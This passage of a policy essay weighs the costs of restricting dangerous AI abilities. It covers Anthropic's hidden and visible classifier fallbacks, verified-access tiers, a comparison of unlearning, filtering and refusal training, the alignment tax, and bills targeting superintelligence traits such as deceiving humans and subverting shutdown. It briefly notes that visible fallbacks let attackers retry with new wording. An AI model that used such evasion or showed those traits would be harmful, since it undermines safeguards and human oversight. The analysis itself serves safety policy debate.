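Unlike the other restrictions, the one on AI development began with Anthropic's concern that Fable 5 might help other companies build equally powerful systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic wanted to block a small range of work, such as building pretraining systems or designing specialised chips, without affecting most AI research.

At first, the system responded to these requests by altering Fable 5's capabilities while the model was running, instead of passing them to another model. Users couldn't see the change. Two days after the release, Anthropic's revised system card described a replacement that works like the other classifiers and visibly switches to an Opus model.

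The brief trial was a rare commercial attempt to lower an ability inside the model. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. Anthropic discusses these failures as a possible welfare concern, because the model appeared distressed, and says that the version it launched didn't increase apparent distress. It doesn't report how much that version lowered performance on AI development or anything else. The prototypes' failures may have been partly intended, since the aim was to make the model less useful for AI development. But a model that reasons badly is worse than one that is merely less capable, particularly if the user doesn't know about the change.

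When the reduction is hidden, a researcher who gets a bad answer also can't tell whether the model made a mistake, the question was too hard or a classifier wrongly flagged the request, and so doesn't know to report the error or switch to another tool. If the fallback is visible, users know which answers came from the weaker model, but attackers also learn when a request has triggered the safeguards, which makes it easier to try again with different wording.

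Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the launch and later restored it. It gave no reason in the notices on its launch page, so the suspension isn't evidence about the classifiers. But it does show a practical limit of selling one model in two forms, because withdrawing the model also takes it away from people who never ask about biology or security.

### What the August update could and couldn't fix

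On August 7, Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts for feedback and retrained the classifier. People could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, and doctors could use it for more clinical work.

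Anthropic says the launch classifier blocked requests that were clearly harmful, dual use, or very probably harmless. The company blocks the last group as a safety margin because it resembles the other two. The update shrank that margin but left dual-use requests blocked, and Fable 5 still does not answer questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Better classifiers should keep reducing the first part of the tax, because there is a right answer to whether a question about blood tests is dangerous. They can't do the same for dual-use requests. One example Anthropic gives is live vaccines, which scientists can't make without growing the pathogen they want to protect against. Another is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. Even if a classifier recognised such work every time,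 Anthropic would still have to decide whether to allow it. The 85% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of the remaining tax better classifiers can remove.

How much these blocks hinder users also depends on which model answers instead. By August this was Opus 5, which is much stronger than Opus 4.8. On Anthropic's automated tests of biological and chemical risk, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and slightly better on some, though the company has other evidence that Mythos 5 is still stronger in this area. A stronger fallback model hinders biologists less, but it also withholds less from attackers. If the fallback model catches up with the restricted one, switching to it gives little protection unless the company restricts it too. Anthropic has already had to do this in cybersecurity, where Opus 5 has classifiers much like Fable 5's.

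### Checking the user instead of the request

When the text of a request isn't enough to decide whether to answer it, a company can consider who is asking. In April, Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program with Opus 4.7 for security professionals whose legitimate work the classifiers blocked. When it launched Fable 5, it also planned to give selected biologists access to the model without its biology and chemistry restrictions but with its cyber restrictions. A company can therefore offer the same weights to a security firm, a vaccine laboratory and the general public, and block different subjects for each.

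Roland and colleagues built this arrangement into a network using four removable modules. Anthropic achieved it without separating virology or hacking from anything else inside the model. Such products therefore show that a company can finely divide access to these abilities, but they are not evidence that the abilities are causally separable.

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes in detail:

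| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

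Extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose remain forbidden at every level. Anthropic and the US government together review each application for the highest level.

These levels reduce the burden on people who qualify, but they also add new requirements. Applicants must prove their identity, and an organisation that wants Red Team Access must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and several other security measures. Anthropic generally keeps members' data to monitor for misuse. A firm that wants to use the program for its customers needs a separate approval for each service. The classifiers may also block work that an approved user's level allows.

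Even a skilled, legitimate independent researcher can get only Defense Access, because the higher levels are open only to organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof has to show, among other things, that it registered as a business at least a year ago. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. These limits and delays wouldn't appear in a benchmark score or in the share of sessions with a fallback.

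Biologists waited longer than security professionals for comparable access. In August, Anthropic was still promising to develop a way for researchers to use its most capable models. It has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology restrictions.

OpenAI has a similar program for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026 and gives verified users more freedom than the public. In April, OpenAI offered approved defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work, whereas Anthropic's program mainly adjusts the classifiers around a model. Fine-tuning a separate version can remove refusals that come from the model itself, but it gives the company another set of weights to test and protect.

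Verification depends on sound checks and trustworthy users. An approved employee can misuse the model, and an intruder can take over an approved account, which is presumably why Anthropic asks for strong login security and keeps records. Theft of the model's weights would be more serious, because the classifiers and access levels remove nothing from them. A thief would have the whole model, including its virology and hacking skills. Anthropic believes that a highly sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights, but it doesn't think such states are currently prioritizing this.

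## The full cost of a restriction and the policies that depend on it

Test scores measure only part of the burden a restriction imposes. Even a restriction that leaves a model's abilities intact can be a heavy burden, as security firms have found while waiting for Anthropic to review their applications.

A restriction can weaken abilities it wasn't meant to affect. Every user notices a loss of general capability, while a loss in subjects close to the restricted one mostly matters to specialists. The developer also has to pay for labelling examples of what to remove or block, and may have to pay for more computing to train or run the model. Customers are worse off when a filter blocks their harmless work, when they have to prove who they are, and when the developer holds back a product they could have used.

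Developers pay for labelling and training once, but they pay for screening and vetting as long as the product is on sale. If running a model over its lifetime takes three times as much computing as training it did, screening that adds 1% to the computing used to run it takes as much as 3% of the training run, which is more than the filter in *Deep Ignorance* used. But a bad classifier is much quicker to correct than a bad data filter.

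The table sets the main methods against these costs, with one figure for each.

| Method | Ability lost | Developer's main expense | Harmless work blocked | Example of the cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Mostly in neighbouring subjects | Labelling the training text | None | 7% compute setback in subjects near biology | Shilov and colleagues |
| Gradient routing | Neighbouring, some general | Labelling and a more complex training run | None | 38% setback in the same subjects | Shilov and colleagues |
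| Unlearning | Neighbouring, often general | Testing for damage and recovery | None directly | Fall from 98% to 47% on harmless biology questions | Diamant and colleagues |
| Refusal training | General, if done badly | Writing good examples | Requests that look harmful | 31 points lost on reasoning tests | Huang and colleagues |
| Classifiers with fallback | None in the model | Screening every request | Mostly in neighbouring subjects | Up to 5% of sessions diverted | Anthropic |
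| Vetting users | None | Checking applicants | Work by people who don't qualify | Two-week target for a decision | Anthropic |
| Waiting for better safeguards | None | Lost sales | Everything the new model would have done | Weeks or months | Anthropic |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods because they are in different units, they come from models of very different sizes, and some depend on how well the developer applied the method. Refusal training needn't lower scores by 31 points, for example, since LoRA made models about as safe and hardly affected their reasoning. The methods also differ in how much protection they give, and a restriction that barely weakens other capabilities may still be a poor choice if an attacker can undo it with eight examples.

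### Averages hide who pays

Suppose a classifier diverts 5% of sessions to a weaker model, and a diverted session loses 30% of its value to the user. The average loss is

0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015,

or 1.5%. If the diversions fell evenly on everyone, each user would lose 1.5% and few would notice. But if the classifier diverts every session of a virologist and none of a historian's, the virologist loses 30% and the historian loses nothing. The average is the same in both cases.

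It also counts all sessions as equally valuable. If the diverted sessions are drug research and would have been worth ten times as much as the others, they make up about a third of the total value, and the average loss by value is about 10%.

The average loss can even fall because the restriction drives people away. If half of the virologists leave, diverted sessions fall from 5% of the total to about 2.6%, and the average loss drops to 0.8%, though the restriction is no milder than before. To measure the full loss, a developer would have to choose the groups in advance, by profession for instance, measure the loss in each, and include the people who left.

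### Who can afford the tax

In the 2019 talk *Current Work in AI Alignment*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up by insisting on an aligned AI when an unaligned one would be cheaper or more capable. The size of the tax matters to more than the company that bears it, because it affects whether developers deploy unaligned AI. Nobody would have a reason to do so if there were no tax, whereas a total tax would make an aligned system useless. The actual tax is probably somewhere between these extremes, so it is useful both to lower it and to get developers to accept it, either because they care about the result or because they have agreed to accept it together.

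The same argument applies to withholding an ability, but the distribution of the loss of usefulness among customers matters as well as its size. Suppose a rival company sells an unrestricted model that is 5% less useful for every purpose. If a restriction makes the better model 1.5% less useful to every customer, nobody has a reason to switch. If it makes the model 30% less useful to virologists and doesn't affect anyone else, only the virologists switch.

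When a restriction makes a model less useful mainly to virologists, the company can probably survive losing them as customers, so it can adopt the restriction more easily. The result is worse for public safety, because an attacker who wants help with virology has the same reason to switch to a rival's model. The restriction then protects people only to the extent that the rival restricts its model too, and the rival has gained customers by not doing so.

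Commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, as Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that competition can also push companies to accept the drawbacks of restrictions. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. After a few do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei calls this a race to the top, and concedes that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field.

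Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces others to race by racing for the lead, and that by Amodei's own account it could set a good example from second place. Mowshowitz also suspects that some job candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic will like the answer. Candidates would also have trouble judging restrictions, because they can easily find out that a company has a biology filter, but not how many attackers it stops or how many biologists it hinders.

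A law that binds every developer removes the advantage of skipping a restriction, though the restriction still leaves customers worse off. Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei prefers such pauses to a limit on computing power for AI research because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. Under such a law, the developer with the most precise safeguards could release its model first, so being able to separate dangerous capabilities from useful ones would be worth a lot of money.

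### Published weights and hosted models

A company that hosts its model runs every request on its own computers, so it can screen inputs and outputs and treat a vaccine laboratory differently from an anonymous account. Once the company publishes the weights, the only protection left is that the model lacks certain knowledge, and this works only if the knowledge is hard to restore through further training.

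The two kinds of developer therefore need different kinds of separability. The host needs to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or at least trustworthy users from the rest. The publisher needs causal separability inside the network that holds even if someone with a modest budget retrains the model. Current evidence suggests that a publisher can come close to this for obscure facts by filtering the training data, but not for skills such as programming.

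Publishers also have to be more cautious about where they draw the boundary. Anthropic could block almost all of biology in June, then narrow the block in August when it had a better classifier. A publisher who finds in August that the model is too good at virology can't recall the copies downloaded in June. It is safer to remove more than seems necessary, but this further weakens the model in neighbouring subjects. A publisher could still offer approved laboratories a fuller version of the model, and gradient routing would make this cheaper, but the publisher would then have a second set of weights to guard.

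Hosting also requires keeping the weights from being stolen, a cost that isn't in the table. Anthropic gave the security of its weights as one reason for delaying its next model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A publisher doesn't have this expense once its weights are public.

### Paying in time

On November 30, 2026, Amodei described two delays at Anthropic. One puts off the training of the company's next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The other pauses the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats them as a single six-week delay, but also quotes Amodei's separate reason for pausing releases. Anthropic had found that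 its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models, and would wait until it had improved them.

A classifier that was good enough for one model can be inadequate for the next, even if it is just as accurate. Suppose it misses 5% of harmful requests, and the new model's answers to those requests would do twice as much harm. To keep the risk the same, the company has to cut the miss rate to 2.5%. It can do this at once by lowering the threshold for blocking a request, but the classifier will then also block more harmless work. If the company can accept neither the extra risk nor the extra blocking, it has to wait for a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

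Suppose a new model would have been the best available for 20 weeks, and a pause before release takes up six of them. Every user loses 30% of the benefit. If the company had instead released the model on time and blocked one subject completely, and 3% of users worked in that subject, the average loss would have been 3%. The average loss from the pause is ten times as large, but no profession loses everything. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 on time and made biologists wait, rather than delaying it for everyone.

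The delay also has drawbacks inside the company. Nolan reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect the delays to ruin the company. But the shares had been trading for only eleven days, and the essay announced much besides the pause, so the rise is weak evidence of what the pause will cost.

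How long the pause lasts will depend partly on what Anthropic counts as good enough. Even with better classifiers, a company still has to decide which dual-use requests to allow, so if it waits for a clean separation between acceptable and unacceptable ones, it could wait indefinitely.

### Drexler's AI services

Several proposals for the future of AI depend on some form of separability. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very advanced AI could take the form of comprehensive AI services rather than a single agent with goals of its own. These services would be a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of them would develop new services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any one system being in charge.

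Drexler's proposal allows a service to know about many subjects. A good translator needs broad knowledge of the world, and that knowledge doesn't give it goals beyond the translation. The proposal requires competence at tasks to be separable from the pursuit of open-ended goals, but it doesn't require subjects such as virology and immunology to be separable from each other.

Since 2019, AI has mostly not developed into many specialised systems. Companies sell one general model for translation, programming and research, and Anthropic's general models beat specialised protein models at predicting how virus shells assemble. The experiment by Michaud and colleagues suggests this is partly because some narrow skills may be very hard to learn without broader training. Customers also want AI that can complete whole projects, and a system that coordinates many services to do this starts to resemble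 the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

Defenders of the proposal can answer that a service is a way of running a model, which places no limit on how general the model itself is. The same weights can translate in one process and check code in another, with separate instructions, tools and time limits and no shared memory. Drexler moved towards this view in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), in which some models propose plans, others criticise them, and people oversee the choice.

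I find no flaw in this as a matter of engineering, but it changes what the proposal depends on.

Limits on tools, memory and time are permissions that only a host can enforce. They also do more to contain an AI that pursues its own goals than to stop a person who wants to do harm, since a service that designs just one protein can be dangerous if that protein is harmful.

### Aguirre's three properties

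Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a different line in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He reads AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, as autonomous general intelligence, and sees the danger in systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. A protein-folding program is intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions may be general and intelligent but not autonomous. Aguirre would regulate systems more tightly the more of these properties they combine, hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three, and cap the computing used to train any model at 10²⁷ operations.

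The scheme can preserve most of AI's benefits only if developers can keep autonomy, generality or intelligence low while the other two are high. Generality and intelligence are hard to separate in language models, for the same reasons that the models' test scores correlate, so in practice the scheme depends mostly on keeping autonomy low.

Autonomy may be the easiest of the three to restore. A short program can feed a model's answers back to it, give it tools and tell it to continue until it finishes. If the weights are public, anyone can write that program and turn a general, intelligent but passive model into the combination that Aguirre wants to prevent.

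To work well alone, however, a model needs more than a loop. It also has to keep track of a goal for hours and notice its own mistakes, and a developer could choose not to train it to do that. Epoch AI's second component, which had positive weights on tests of operating a computer, is slight evidence that such skills vary somewhat independently of general ability. But Opus 5 became much better at cyberattacks without deliberate training in them, and skill at long unsupervised tasks might emerge the same way.

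Aguirre's cap and liability rules can do some good even if the three properties turn out to be inseparable. Liability gives developers a reason to find out whether the properties can be separated, because they pay if they are wrong. The cap works without separability because it limits all abilities together, but this means it takes away useful abilities along with dangerous ones. It would also need regular revision, since better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

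### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most demanding of the three proposals is a bill, not yet law, that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, with prison terms of up to 20 years in some cases, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (Associated Press, 2026). It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a hundredth of Aguirre's cap, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

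Separability matters most for a further ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The bill defines these as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. Reason names two of the traits, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more. All five overlap with ordinary work:

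| Listed trait | Harmless work that uses similar abilities |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Programming, mathematics, data analysis |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Finding and repairing security flaws |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Vaccine research, drug design, reactor safety |
| Deceiving humans | Writing fiction, training staff to spot fraud |
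| Modifying its own functions | Maintaining and improving software |

A developer who wanted to keep a leading model legal would have to remove each trait and leave the work in the right-hand column intact. The sponsors seem to assume this is possible. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the new agency the job of supervising "the removal of dangerous capabilities", and its two examples are unauthorised cyberattacks and subverting shutdown commands. Subverting shutdown commands is partly an inclination, which training might change without removing any knowledge. Removing the skills behind a cyberattack from a finished model is much harder, and the unlearning experiments give little reason to think anyone can do it yet.

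Screening probably wouldn't satisfy the ban either, because the ban covers possession and internal use. A company that kept a model with hacking skills behind a perfect classifier would still possess a model with those skills. The criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, so a developer could face them if it relied on a removal method it knew might fail.

*Reason* objects that the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors themselves said when they announced the bill that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. In November, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with research. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus,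 2026) supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone.

Casar replies that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. A supporter could go further and argue that the bill is deliberately broad, because developers who can't separate a dangerous trait from the rest of a model shouldn't have the model until they can. That position is consistent, but it means giving up the whole model to restrict one trait. It is also hard to reconcile with Casar's hope for medical breakthroughs, because an AI good enough to design new drugs will probably be some help in designing a chemical weapon.

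The bill would be easier to meet if it set a level for each trait, as Proud and Fram's test does, and specified how much effort a model must withstand from someone trying to restore the ability. A model could then pass if it gave a weapons designer no more help than a textbook does. Regulators would still have to choose the levels and run the tests, and a developer might have to make a model worse at a good deal of harmless chemistry to stay below them.

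Casar has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Amodei proposes a related limit, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. A waiting period restricts how a company uses a model without changing the model's abilities, so regulators could enforce it even if AI research can't be separated from ordinary programming. But the company's researchers would also have to do without the model's help on harmless projects, unless the rule could separate those projects from work on the model's successor.
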